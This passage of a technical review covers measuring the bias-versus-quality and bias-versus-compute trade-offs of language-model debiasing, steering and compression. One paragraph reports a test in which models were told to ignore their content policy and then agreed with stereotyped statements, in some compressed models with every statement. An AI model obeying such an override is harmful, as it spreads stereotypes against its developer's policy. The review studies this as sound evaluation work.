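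$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\int_0^v (v-u)^\gamma \max(0,\, T(u) - b)\, du}{\int_0^v (v-u)^\gamma (1-b)\, du}$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.6. Method A's accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.9 at a violation of 0.2 and then stays level. Method B's accuracy reaches 0.8 at a violation of 0.05 and stays there. With $\gamma = 0$ and $v = 1$, which gives the plain area, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.49. With $\gamma = 1$ and $v = 0.2$, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.39. The second ranking suits a user who needs low violations, but the ranking now depends on the choice of $\gamma$ and $v$, as it depended on the selection rule before. Xian and colleagues used $\gamma = 1$ and set $v$ to the violation of the most accurate classifier among the configurations built on language models, so adding a method can change the cutoff.

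Their baseline for "no debiasing" is worth copying. It randomly mixes the untreated classifier's answers with those of a classifier that always gives the most common answer. Varying the mix traces a straight line between the two classifiers' results, and a debiasing method should at least beat such a line. On the biographies, INLP does not always do so. Using its mildest setting for two thirds of people and labelling the rest professors would give about 75% fairness at 64% accuracy, while INLP's own stronger setting reached the same fairness at 53.8% accuracy.

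The area under a trade-off curve describes a method only under particular conditions. In tests of open models on one income dataset, the probability-based classifier did best with fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, but classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors overtook it with the most labelled data.

### From classification to generated text

Both experiments concern classification, where each item has a right answer and both axes have natural limits. Han and colleagues expect their framework to carry over to text generation, but some parts have to change.

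Perplexity has no upper limit, so measuring the area under a trade-off curve requires a reference point, which raises the same difficulties as it does for hypervolume. Perplexity alone also cannot replace accuracy. A model that answers every prompt with the same ordinary sentence has no gap between groups and may have low perplexity, so an evaluator also needs to measure whether the text fits the prompt. Sampling also adds noise, so each debiasing strength needs many continuations of the same prompts.

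Early sweeps on generated text followed this plan only in part. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* varied the bias threshold at which UDDIA intervenes, using the simple gender prompts, and plotted bias against perplexity. UDDIA reached combinations of lower bias and lower perplexity than A-INLP did, and changing its threshold gave more control over the balance between the two. Changing Self-Debias's setting had little effect. The paper used a learned strength for A-INLP because strengths set by hand had given unstable perplexity in earlier work. Such instability is worth reporting because it means a user who wants slightly less bias cannot safely increase the strength.

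In the paper's sweep on toxic language, UDDIA produced less toxic text than DExperts when perplexity had to stay below 27. DExperts steers the model with two additional models. DExperts at a high strength produced the least toxic text in the sweep, but with worse fluency.

### Feature steering and steering vectors

Steering methods are well suited to sweeps, because their strength is a single number that one can change without retraining. During the forward pass they add a vector to the model's internal state:

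$$h' = h + \beta v$$

The vector $v$ represents a concept and $\beta$ is the strength. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) took its vectors from dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, called features, that people can often interpret. It tested 29 features related to bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, now several generations old, at nine strengths between −20 and 20.

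Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and PubMedQA. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply, and the range was similar for all 29 features. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while they turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias. At 0, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote one with "she" and added a comment on men in nursing. At 12, it rambled about elementary school teachers instead of completing the sentence.

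Within the safe range, a feature for multiple perspectives lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17% at a strength of 5, without reducing BBQ accuracy. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias but reduced accuracy somewhat. Increasing the strength of the feature for gender bias awareness from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, so a feature's label is a poor guide to whether strengthening or weakening it will reduce bias. Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question because more would have required too much computing, and this left visible noise in the curves.

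Later studies ran sweeps on open models. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) calculated a vector for each of eight types of bias from 300 pairs of BBQ answers and tried strengths from −2 to 2 on Mistral 7B. At a strength of 1.6, accuracy on BBQ validation questions rose by 13.6% and accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.8%. At higher strengths BBQ accuracy fell too, so a lower strength is better on both measures.

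On the test questions, the vectors improved BBQ accuracy by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for a prompt asking for fairness and 6.2% for LoRA fine-tuning. But Siddique and colleagues tuned the vectors' strength on BBQ and compared them with one version of each other method. Their "Self-Debias" generated several answers and asked the model whether each contained bias. This is a different method from the one with the $\lambda$ setting, so its result does not belong on the curve in the table above.

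*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) examines whether six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters continue text in African American English (AAE) in the same dialect or switch to standard English. The team averaged the difference between each model's internal states for AAE and standard versions of 7,000 tweets, then added this average difference at the four layers that most affected the model's preference between the two dialects. They tried six strengths on 1,000 validation pairs, chose one for each model and ran the test once on 2,000 new pairs.

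| | AAE continuation chosen after AAE text (%): base, LoRA, steering | Perplexity on standard English: base, LoRA, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6, 42.7, 56.9 | 20.6, 23.1, 24.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3, 45.1, 58.3 | 26.7, 27.4, 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3, 53.7, 65.4 | 15.5, 15.6, 15.7 |

Across the six models, steering raised the share of matching choices by 18 to 24 points. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% on five models but by 19.4% on Phi-3, so the loss of fluency that comes with a similar gain depends heavily on the model. Scores on MMLU and on a mathematics test changed by at most 2.5 points.

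In these three rows, steering clearly shifts the preference further than LoRA does, but it also has slightly higher perplexity. The table has only one LoRA setting. A LoRA curve would show whether more training could reach the same preference, and how that would affect perplexity. The team chose each steering strength "to balance bias reduction and language modeling ability", so the comparison could depend on that choice, as the result of the biography experiment did.

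Three other sweeps of 2026 deal with biases in reasoning rather than social bias, but their lessons about method carry over:

- In *CogBias* (2026), the best strengths were 3 to 5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 7 or 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, at different layers. Equal strengths therefore do not mean equal interventions, and a plot should compare outcomes rather than settings. All of the best settings brought the bias score to zero, so only a second measure could separate them.
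- *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found little loss of fluency at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and clear damage from 0.8. Scores on questions of factual knowledge fell steeply, while formal logic often held up better, so the position of the bend depends on the quality measure.
- *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) added a control that other sweeps could use, a random direction at the same strength. On questions without a misleading cue, models kept 94% to 98% of their accuracy under the chosen direction and 99% under the random one. The loss thus came from the particular direction and not just from disturbing the model. In return, steering corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the misleading cues had caused.

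### Is a sweep worth its cost?

Testing ten strengths with five random seeds each takes 50 runs, compared with one for a simple table. Fine-tuning and adversarial training may require a new training run for every strength. With steering or Self-Debias, the evaluator only changes a number and generates the text again. Xian and colleagues could compare up to 24 configurations per dataset because they kept the language model fixed and retrained only the small classifier.

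Teams also save computing by running sweeps on less data. The UDDIA paper's main toxicity test used 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, while its sweep used five for each of 1,000, a fiftieth as many in total. Schick and colleagues calculated RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity on a tenth of their test text. The dialect study used 8,000 pairs per model for six validation runs and one test run, four times as many as for the test run alone, but this gave a test result for only one steering strength.

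Another reply to the objection is that a few well-chosen points are enough. The biography experiment supports this. Han and colleagues published results for three to seven settings per method. Connecting these points with straight lines, ending at the classifier that always predicts "professor", gives areas of 44.6 for DADV, 44.0 for A-ADV, 43.7 for ADV and 40.0 for INLP. All four are within 0.2 of the published areas, and the methods rank in the same order.

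However, those points came from a full sweep, and poorly placed points can mislead. If Schick and colleagues had tested GPT2-XL only at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 100$, a straight line between the two results would have predicted a perplexity of 19.4 at the level of unwanted text that $\lambda = 10$ reached. The measured value was 17.6, so the line would have missed the part of the curve where debiasing barely raised perplexity. A sweep on a small sample can find the bend, and a full test of four or five strengths around it can then measure it properly.

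Each method should get the same number of settings and seeds, so that none has more chances to look good by luck.

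## Measurements of time, memory and extra model calls

Two methods can have the same bias and perplexity scores even though one takes many times as long to generate a sentence. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* gives an early example in its tests of toxic language. Untreated GPT2-Large took 0.03 seconds per token and used 4.5 GiB of memory. PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state by following gradients at every token, took 1.40 seconds per token and used 5.6 GiB. DExperts took only 0.10 seconds per token but used 11.5 GiB, because it keeps two additional models in memory. A hundred tokens would therefore take 140 seconds with PPLM and 10 with DExperts, but of the two, only PPLM would fit on a graphics card with 8 GiB of memory.

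### Why cost measures disagree

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, argue that any single measure of computing cost can mislead. In one example, an image model cuts each picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Larger patches raise the number of parameters by 10% but shorten the input from 785 tokens to 17. The model then needs 84 times fewer arithmetic operations and runs 65 times faster, yet it would look slightly less efficient if only parameters were compared.

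In debiasing, too, the number of trained parameters can be a poor guide to training time. The parameter-efficient methods that Xie and Lukasiewicz tested train only a tiny share of the parameters but save less than a third of the training time, because every training example still has to pass through the whole network, including the frozen part.

One can count arithmetic operations without choosing a machine, but they have no universal definition, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and others as two, so two counts for the same model can differ by a factor of two. The count also leaves out the time a chip spends fetching data from memory, and it doesn't distinguish operations that can run in parallel from those that must run one after another.

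Running sequences in parallel can keep the added time small. Self-Debias processes a second sequence, which roughly doubles the arithmetic for every token, but in the GPT-2 experiment it took only 0.01 seconds longer per 100 tokens than the untreated model.

Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) offer a likely explanation in *The Framework Tax*. The main processor has to send the graphics card an instruction for each piece of arithmetic, and software such as PyTorch needs a fixed time for each instruction. When the inputs are small, the card finishes its work before the next instruction arrives and then waits. In their tests, the time for a forward pass stayed constant as they increased the batch size (the number of texts the model processes together) until the batch was large enough to keep the card busy. The card probably processed the second sequence in Self-Debias in time it would otherwise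 have spent waiting.

On a busy server, requests from many users leave the card little idle time, so the same method could nearly halve the number of requests the server handles per second. This is a loss of throughput, the amount of work done per second. Timing one answer measures latency, the time a user waits. If a server processes 100 requests together in one second, its throughput is 100 requests per second, but every user still waits the full second.

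Fernandez and colleagues also found that making layers wider added no time at small batch sizes, but adding layers did, because each layer brings more instructions. A debiasing method that inserts many small operations can therefore slow a model more than the amount of added arithmetic would account for.

A team that rents hardware pays for the time it runs, but commercial model providers usually charge by the token, including tokens the user never sees. Generating eight answers in parallel and keeping the best may take little longer than generating one, but the output costs about eight times as much. Electricity use can also be measured, since graphics cards can report how much power they are using.

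### What has to stay the same

Times in seconds are comparable only if the hardware, batch size, output length and software are the same. Software alone can change the time more than the choice of debiasing method does. Fernandez and colleagues ran the same models, one text at a time, in ordinary PyTorch and in two systems that prepare the whole computation in advance. The two systems gave average speed-ups of 34% and 71% over PyTorch. By comparison, A-INLP caused a 33% slowdown in the GPT-2 experiment.

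Some debiasing methods may also rule out software techniques that make a model run faster. One such technique records the instructions for a forward pass and replays them as a single operation, which works only if the sequence of instructions never changes. With UDDIA, the sequence can change from token to token because the method intervenes only at some of them. A slowdown measured in ordinary PyTorch may therefore understate the slowdown for a company that relies on this technique.

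Published timings sometimes break these rules. In the combined test of bias and toxicity in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, untreated GPT2-Large takes 0.05 seconds per token, while DAPT, the same network after further training on harmless text, takes 0.03. The two perform the same computation for every token and should be equally fast. UDDIA-b adds computation to GPT2-Large, yet it is also listed as faster than the untreated model, at 0.04 seconds. The timings probably come from different runs, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 seconds in that table is weak evidence that one method is faster than another.

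Debiasing can change the length of a model's output, so total time alone can mislead. A model that has learned to decline a request in ten words will finish sooner than one that answers in a hundred, even if it generates each word no faster. Time per token corrects for this, but it doesn't reflect the extra time needed when a method makes the model write twice as much. Evaluators should report both total time and time per token, along with the average output length and the share of refusals.

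Raj and colleagues describe their conditions well enough for others to repeat the measurement. They timed 100 inputs, 20 from each of their five bias benchmarks, on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They processed one input at a time, always chose the most probable token and stopped each answer at 64 tokens. They ran the models in 4-bit form, a kind of compression that may itself affect bias. The times exclude loading the model.

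| | Seconds per input, untreated → revision | GPU-hours per 1,000 inputs, untreated → revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.72 → 5.47 | 0.76 → 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.62 → 17.31 | 2.40 → 4.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.22 → 14.55 | 2.00 → 4.04 |

Revision doubled the time on all three models, as expected when a model answers everything twice. Adding a worked example to the revision prompt changed the time by at most 0.1 seconds. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must write its answer one token at a time. A provider that charges by the token would still bill for the longer prompt.

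The 70-billion-parameter Llama was faster than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, so predicting speed from model size would have ranked the two incorrectly. Qwen may have written longer answers, or the software may have run its architecture less efficiently.

The GPU-hours in the table are projected by multiplying the seconds per input by 1,000 and dividing by 3,600. They apply to a GPU that serves one user at a time. A server that processes large batches would need far fewer GPU-hours with or without revision, but revision might still roughly double the number.

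### Counting calls to the generator and the judge

Running times depend on many conditions, so counting model calls is an appealing alternative. Raheem counts them for three decoding-time schemes in which a judge model rates the generator's text word by word.

In this test, Best-of-N chose from three candidates for each word. Sequential revised a word at most twice, and only if the judge rated its fairness too low. In the third scheme, Constitutional, the generator checks its own word against eight written principles and revises it if it finds a violation. The judge then only rates the result.

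Most words, such as "the" or "walked", carry no stereotype, so Raheem also tried a gate to reduce computation. The gate first prompts the generator for a yes or no on whether the proposed word could reinforce a stereotype in this context, and the full scheme runs only if the output is yes.

The table gives the calls per word when GPT-4o-mini wrote the text. The last column adds the two kinds of call.

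| | Generator | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-N through an API | 3.00 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| Best-of-N inside the decoder | 1.00 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| Sequential | 1.08 | 1.15 | 2.23 |
| Constitutional | 2.65 | 1.40 | 4.05 |
| Best-of-N through an API, with gate | 2.39 | 0.19 | 2.58 |
| Sequential, with gate | 2.21 | 0.51 | 2.72 |
| Constitutional, with gate | 2.72 | 0.32 | 3.04 |

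The two rows for Best-of-N without the gate differ only in where the scheme runs. Through an API, each candidate requires a separate call. Inside the decoder, one forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the program can take the three most probable as candidates.

The 1.00 for the decoder is calculated, not measured. The two versions would not always choose among the same candidates, because three separate calls can all return the same word, which Raheem found to be a common problem with smaller models, while the three most probable tokens always differ. The calculation also works only for single-token words.

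Without the gate, Sequential needed the fewest calls of the three schemes. It also raised the fairness rating of the finished texts from 0.46 to 0.64. Adding the gate increased its calls from 2.23 to 2.72 per word, or from 446 to 544 over the whole test, which covered ten prompts with twenty words each. Sequential made only 16 revisions without the gate, so there was little work for the gate to save. The gate added 200 calls, one for every word, and saved 128 calls to the judge, while the number of revisions rose by 26. The gated version also reduced bias less, so the ungated version did better on both bias and total calls.

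For the other two schemes, the gate lowered the total. How much the gate helps also depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words, Qwen 2.5 flagged 6.5% and Llama 3.2 flagged 19.5%, but Gemma 3 flagged 95.5%, so nearly every word with Gemma goes through both the gate's extra call and the full scheme.

However, adding up the calls assumes that each takes the same time and money. For Sequential, the gate replaces 0.64 judge calls per word with 1.13 generator calls, so it saves time or money if a judge call is more than about 1.8 times as slow or as expensive as a generator call. This is quite possible, because the gate's answer is a single word, while the judge writes two ratings or a sentence of criticism. A judge call that the study counts as one pass can take a dozen or more forward passes in the strict sense, one for each token the judge writes. A count of tokens or seconds might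 therefore favour the gate.

The figure of 1.00 for no debiasing also omits the extra computation needed to generate text one word at a time. GPT-4o-mini normally writes a whole answer in one call. Writing 500 words one at a time takes 500 calls, and each call has to include all the text so far, so the model reprocesses about 125,000 words in total. The schemes' overhead of two to five calls per word therefore greatly understates how much more computation they need than ordinary use.

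The test used only 200 words, so one prompt needing several more revisions would noticeably change Sequential's figure of 1.08. Raheem acknowledges that the test is too small for firm conclusions. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge and graded the final texts.

### When a one-time cost pays for itself

Training with a one-time cost $S$ becomes cheaper than revision after $S/c$ inputs, where $c$ is the cost that revision adds to each input. On Llama-3.1-8B, revision adds 0.76 GPU-hours per 1,000 inputs. If training takes 10 GPU-hours, an assumed figure, the break-even point is

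$$n = \frac{10}{0.76 / 1000} \approx 13{,}000 \text{ inputs}$$

A service with 1,000 requests a day would reach this in two weeks, but the result depends heavily on what one includes in the training time. Each training run by Raj and colleagues went through 480 examples three times. They used Llama-3.3-70B to write about 65,000 training answers for the whole dataset, although a single run used only a few hundred. The table is based on the assumptions that training takes two seconds per example and that writing each answer takes 7.22 seconds, the time Llama-3.3-70B took per input in the latency test.

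| What the one-time cost includes | GPU-hours | Break-even (inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 0.8 | 1,050 |
| Assumed cost in the example above | 10 | 13,000 |
| One training run and the whole dataset | 132 | 173,000 |

The first figure is a fair measure for a user who downloads the finished dataset, and the last is a fair measure for a team that has to build a similar dataset for another language. The team must also repeat the one-time work whenever it replaces its model, so the relevant number of inputs is how many each version of the model will handle.

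A break-even calculation doesn't make sense here because training alone barely reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B, while revision roughly halved it. A calculation in GPU-hours also omits the extra 2.75 seconds that users wait for each revised answer.

Tables of time per token leave out one-time costs such as the search for Trigger's added words, which took several hours. If the search took five hours, it would add 1.8 seconds to each text when spread over 10,000 texts of 100 tokens. That is more than the 1.34 seconds the longer prompts added in the GPT-2 experiment. Over a million texts, the search would add only 0.02 seconds to each. But the words did not work reliably with different prompts, so some users would have to repeat the search.

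Debiasing can also take less training but more computation per token. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea behind DExperts. They fine-tuned one small model on stereotyped sentences and another on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. At every token, they added the difference between the two models' outputs to the output of a larger model. Fine-tuning the small models took about 5 minutes, compared with about 20 for fine-tuning the larger model directly.

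In one of the two set-ups, the small models have 124 million parameters each and the larger one has 345 million, so running the small models alongside the larger one raises the arithmetic per token by roughly 72%. If time rises in proportion, the extra computation cancels the 15 minutes saved once the system has produced as much text as the larger model alone would write in 21 minutes. If the system generates one text at a time, this may happen even sooner, because the two small models together have as many layers as the larger one.

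Direct fine-tuning also gave slightly better results in the tests. With the small models, however, a user can change the strength of the debiasing without retraining.

Tong and colleagues also compare their method with retraining GPT-3 from scratch, which would take 288 years on a single V100 card. Almost any debiasing method uses little compute by that standard. It would be more useful to compare their method with the alternative that reduces bias as much with the least compute, after some tuning to make that alternative more efficient too. Dehghani and colleagues make a similar point about claims that a new method is almost as good as an old one with a fraction of the training compute. The old method might also have been almost as good with less training.

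### Plotting bias against time

If a setting changes how much computing a method needs, testing several values can show what the additional computing achieves. Cheng and colleagues varied the interval at which BiasFilter scores its parallel continuations and plotted the bias score against execution time, using Llama-3-8B on one A800 card. An interval of about 128 tokens gave the best balance between the two. Shorter intervals took more time, and with longer ones the judge had too few chances to steer the text.

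In the main test, answers could be up to 512 tokens long, and BiasFilter considered up to eight candidates at a time. Rating them every 128 tokens takes four rounds and at most 32 ratings per answer. Rating them every 32 tokens would raise the maximum to 128. Each rating compares the probabilities that the trained judge and its untrained version assign to the text, so both models must read every candidate.

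With eight candidates, the model generates up to 4,096 tokens for a 512-token answer, and the interval hardly affects this total. The candidates can share forward passes on a single GPU, so generation may take less than eight times as long. Cheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, for which a user who pays by the token could pay about eight times as much for output.

At 128 tokens, BiasFilter lowered the average bias score of Llama-3-8B's continuations from 16.5 to 10.5, on a scale from 0 to 99. It scored lower than all six other methods on each of the four types of bias in that test. But the plot of bias against time includes only BiasFilter, at different settings. Some of the other methods need far less computation per answer, and a user with a strict time limit would need to see them on the same plot.

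Generating fewer candidates could also reduce computation. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of new continuations for each surviving text between three and seven, and the bias score changed only slightly. Using three instead of seven would cut the amount of generated text by more than half.

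## Compression experiments: saving compute can change bias

Developers can also save computing by compressing the model, which may unintentionally change its bias. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets some weights to zero so that suitable hardware can skip them. Caching keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not recompute them for each new token. An exact cache does not change the output, but quantising the cache may.

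A compressed model has to be tested for bias separately because its probabilities differ slightly from the original's. If the original gives a neutral answer a probability of 51% and a stereotyped one 49%, a tiny shift can reverse the choice, but almost no shift will if the probabilities are 98% and 2%. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 50 quantised models. Roughly 10% to 20% of answers changed after quantisation when the original model was very uncertain, but when it was confident, fewer than 2% changed on most of the datasets.

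### Different methods, different shifts

Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, compressed three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3.1 and Mistral. They quantised the weights to 8 or 4 bits, and tried AWQ, a 4-bit method that takes account of the model's internal activity on sample text. They also quantised the cache in the two LLaMA models. They pruned half of the weights with a method called Wanda, either with no set pattern or by removing two in every four, a pattern that graphics cards can exploit.

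The experiments used six measures of bias. CrowS-Pairs scores changed by at most five points, but scores on tests of what the models wrote or decided changed much more. DiscrimEval, for example, describes 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varies the person's age, gender and race. Its bias score is the average gap between the highest and lowest probability of a "yes". AWQ raised this score from 0.22 to 0.49 on LLaMA-2 and from 0.10 to 0.21 on Mistral, but only from 0.19 to 0.21 on LLaMA-3.1.

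In another test, the team told the models to ignore their content policy and then asked whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. The team ran the test with and without the chat template, the developer's standard format for prompts.

| Agreement with stereotypes (%) | Original | AWQ | Pruned, two in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no template | 21 | 94 | 6 |
| Mistral, with template | 0 | 2 | 10 |
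| LLaMA-3.1, no template | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1, with template | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Without the template, AWQ made Mistral agree with nearly every statement and LLaMA-3.1 with none. Patterned pruning appeared to remove LLaMA-3.1's bias entirely without the template, but with the template, the pruned model agreed with every statement. These results come from always choosing the most probable token. When the team sampled tokens instead, the pruned model with the template agreed with 26% of statements, so the results also depend on the decoding rule.

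Some of the apparent improvements came from broken text. With sampling and no template, patterned pruning cut LLaMA-3.1's agreement from 20% to 3%, but 96% of the pruned model's replies took no position. A quarter of the words in its replies were not in the dictionary, compared with 11% before pruning. Quantising the cache had the mildest effect. At 4 bits, it lowered the DiscrimEval score of both LLaMA models to 0.08 without the template, but changed nothing with the template.

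### Why accuracy and perplexity miss the change

Kirsten and colleagues ran no general accuracy test such as MMLU, but one of their six measures checks facts about countries, which gives some indication of accuracy. On that measure, AWQ barely changed Mistral's average error, from 0.43 to 0.44, in the same format in which the model's agreement with stereotypes rose to 94%.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, measured both MMLU accuracy and bias. When they applied 4-bit AWQ to Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.8%, but the bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions also rose, from 3.8 to 7.0. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same method lowered accuracy by one point and the bias score from 2.2 to 1.6. A developer who checked only accuracy would have judged the compression more successful on Llama, where it increased bias.

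The choice of bias measure can also reverse the result. With 3-bit AWQ, Llama's BBQ score rose to 13.0, but its stereotype score on RedditBias, which compares sentence probabilities, improved from 73.4 to 66.7. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantisation made both the stereotyped and the opposite sentences less probable. The model's predictions became less certain overall, which pushes a stereotype score towards 50, as random guessing does.

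Perplexity is also a poor indicator of whether compression has introduced bias. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times each, at five levels of precision. They counted a question as newly biased if the original model never gave the stereotyped answer and the compressed model gave it at least once.

| | 4-bit: rise in perplexity | 4-bit: newly biased | 3-bit: rise in perplexity | 3-bit: newly biased |
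|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

Mistral's perplexity rose least at both 4 and 3 bits, yet it had the most newly biased answers at 4 bits and three times as many as Qwen at 3 bits. Rerunning the original model would also produce a few newly biased answers by chance. But at 8 bits, where the models are almost unchanged, the share of newly biased answers was below 1%, so chance explains little of the 3-bit result.

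Ordinary bias tests can also miss problems. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) compressed the much newer Qwen3.6-27B to as little as about one bit per weight. The model still refused 98% of harmful requests and chose the unbiased option on about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions. However, an independent AI judge found stereotypes in 24% of its open-ended answers at 4 bits and 27% at the two stronger compression settings, so most of the problem was already present at 4 bits. A weaker judge from the same family as the model found far fewer stereotypes but a steeper rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%. On a second benchmark, the rate found by the independent judge rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. Compression may well increase bias in open-ended answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

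### Evidence that compression can reduce bias

Some studies have found that compression reduces bias. Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, tested pruning and distillation on GPT-2. They found that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, consistently lowered both toxicity and bias. They suggest that compression may act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) objects that Xu and Hu relied partly on ready-made distilled models, whose training they could not control, and did not account for random variation between training runs. It also cites two studies in which distilled models were more biased.

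A newer study by Marcuzzi and colleagues prompted models for toxic text about particular groups. Compressing Llama with 4-bit AWQ cut the toxic share of its output from 88.9% to 76.6%, and shorter answers did not explain most of the effect. However, the gap in toxicity between groups hardly changed.

Hua and colleagues' results help to reconcile these findings. After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of their comparisons showed a significant change in a bias score, with increases and decreases about equally common. Even where the overall score stayed the same, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Across the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased BBQ answers became 10.3% less common for short people and 7% more common for men. Studies that use different models, groups or benchmarks can therefore easily reach opposite conclusions.

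### Pruning with a debiasing term

Proskurina and colleagues designed Debias-SparseGPT to control changes in bias during pruning. It builds on SparseGPT, which runs sample text through a model and prunes the model layer by layer. SparseGPT removes the weights that affect a layer's output least and adjusts the others to compensate. The debiasing version uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men.

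Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be a layer's inputs for the two sentences, $W$ its original weights and $\hat W$ the pruned ones. The method looks for the $\hat W$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|WX_0-\hat WX_0\|^2+\tfrac12\|WX_1-\hat WX_1\|^2+\|W(X_0-X_1)-\hat W(X_0-X_1)\|^2$$

The first two terms keep the layer's output for each sentence close to the original. The new third term preserves the difference between the two outputs.

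A simplified case, with two weights of equal size and no interactions between inputs, shows how this changes which weights are removed. The first weight multiplies an input that is 1 for both sentences, and the second multiplies an input that is 1 for one sentence and 0 for the other. In SparseGPT, the damage from removing a weight is proportional to $x_0^2 + x_1^2$, which is 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so SparseGPT removes the second. The new term adds $2(x_0 - x_1)^2$, which raises the second weight's total to 3 and leaves the first's at 2, so the first is removed instead.

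The new term protects whatever distinctions the original model makes between groups, fair or unfair. If the method worked perfectly, the pruned model would be exactly as biased as the original. The method is designed to prevent new bias, so any reduction in bias relative to the original model needs another explanation.

The team tested nine models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They removed 25% or 50% of the weights, either from anywhere in a matrix or in a fixed pattern of one or two out of every four weights. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Both fairness columns give the percentage of correct "not stated" answers.

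| Weights removed | UnQover: SparseGPT, debiasing version | BBQ: SparseGPT, debiasing version | Perplexity: SparseGPT, debiasing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.1 | 76.4 | 6.99 |
| 25%, anywhere | 27.3, 34.9 | 71.3, 72.3 | 7.31, 7.32 |
| 25%, one in four | 35.6, 60.5 | 67.1, 70.7 | 8.17, 8.19 |
| 50%, anywhere | 27.4, 28.6 | 49.7, 46.2 | 11.26, 11.34 |
| 50%, two in four | 31.6, 31.6 | 43.1, 44.8 | 29.36, 30.86 |

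The jump to 60.5, which produced the large improvement in DTO described earlier, comes with almost no increase in perplexity compared with SparseGPT, but it appears in only one row. Removing the same number of weights without the pattern gives 34.9, and removing half of them gives little or no gain. Every pruned version has lower BBQ accuracy than the original model.

Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama changed so much because the original model had low confidence in its UnQover answers. It gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.55 when it was right and 0.60 when it was wrong, compared with 0.96 and 0.87 for Qwen-2.5-7B. A small shift towards "Not stated" could therefore flip thousands of close decisions, and each flip would raise the UnQover score because "Not stated" is always the right answer.

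With the one-in-four pattern, the debiasing version beat SparseGPT on UnQover for all nine models, but the median gain was only 3.2 points. Vicuna-7B's score rose from 17.8 to 21.5, well below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. Four of the nine models ended below their own uncompressed scores. On BBQ, the debiasing version did better than SparseGPT on five models and worse on four. CrowS-Pairs scores changed by at most 2.2 points, and by less than one point on seven of the models. The method seems to help a little with one kind of question, and Llama's result is an outlier.

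The sample text also matters, sometimes more than the debiasing term. When the team removed two of every four weights from Qwen-2.5-7B using only StereoSet sentences, the debiasing version scored 24.9 on UnQover, lower than SparseGPT's 28.5. Adding 256 ordinary chatbot dialogues raised the debiasing version to 47.3 and SparseGPT to 42.5. The dialogues added 14 to 22 points, while the debiasing term added about five once the dialogues were included.

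### Comparing methods at equal compute

Evaluators should measure bias on the compressed version that people will use, with the same template and decoding rule. They cannot safely pick the least biased model and then compress it, because compression can change how models rank. On one conversation benchmark, Hua and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-3B move from fifth to first among ten models after 4-bit quantisation. Labels such as "4-bit" are also too imprecise to describe a compressed model. Ferrara measured a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" version at 2.8, because some parts of the network keep a higher precision.

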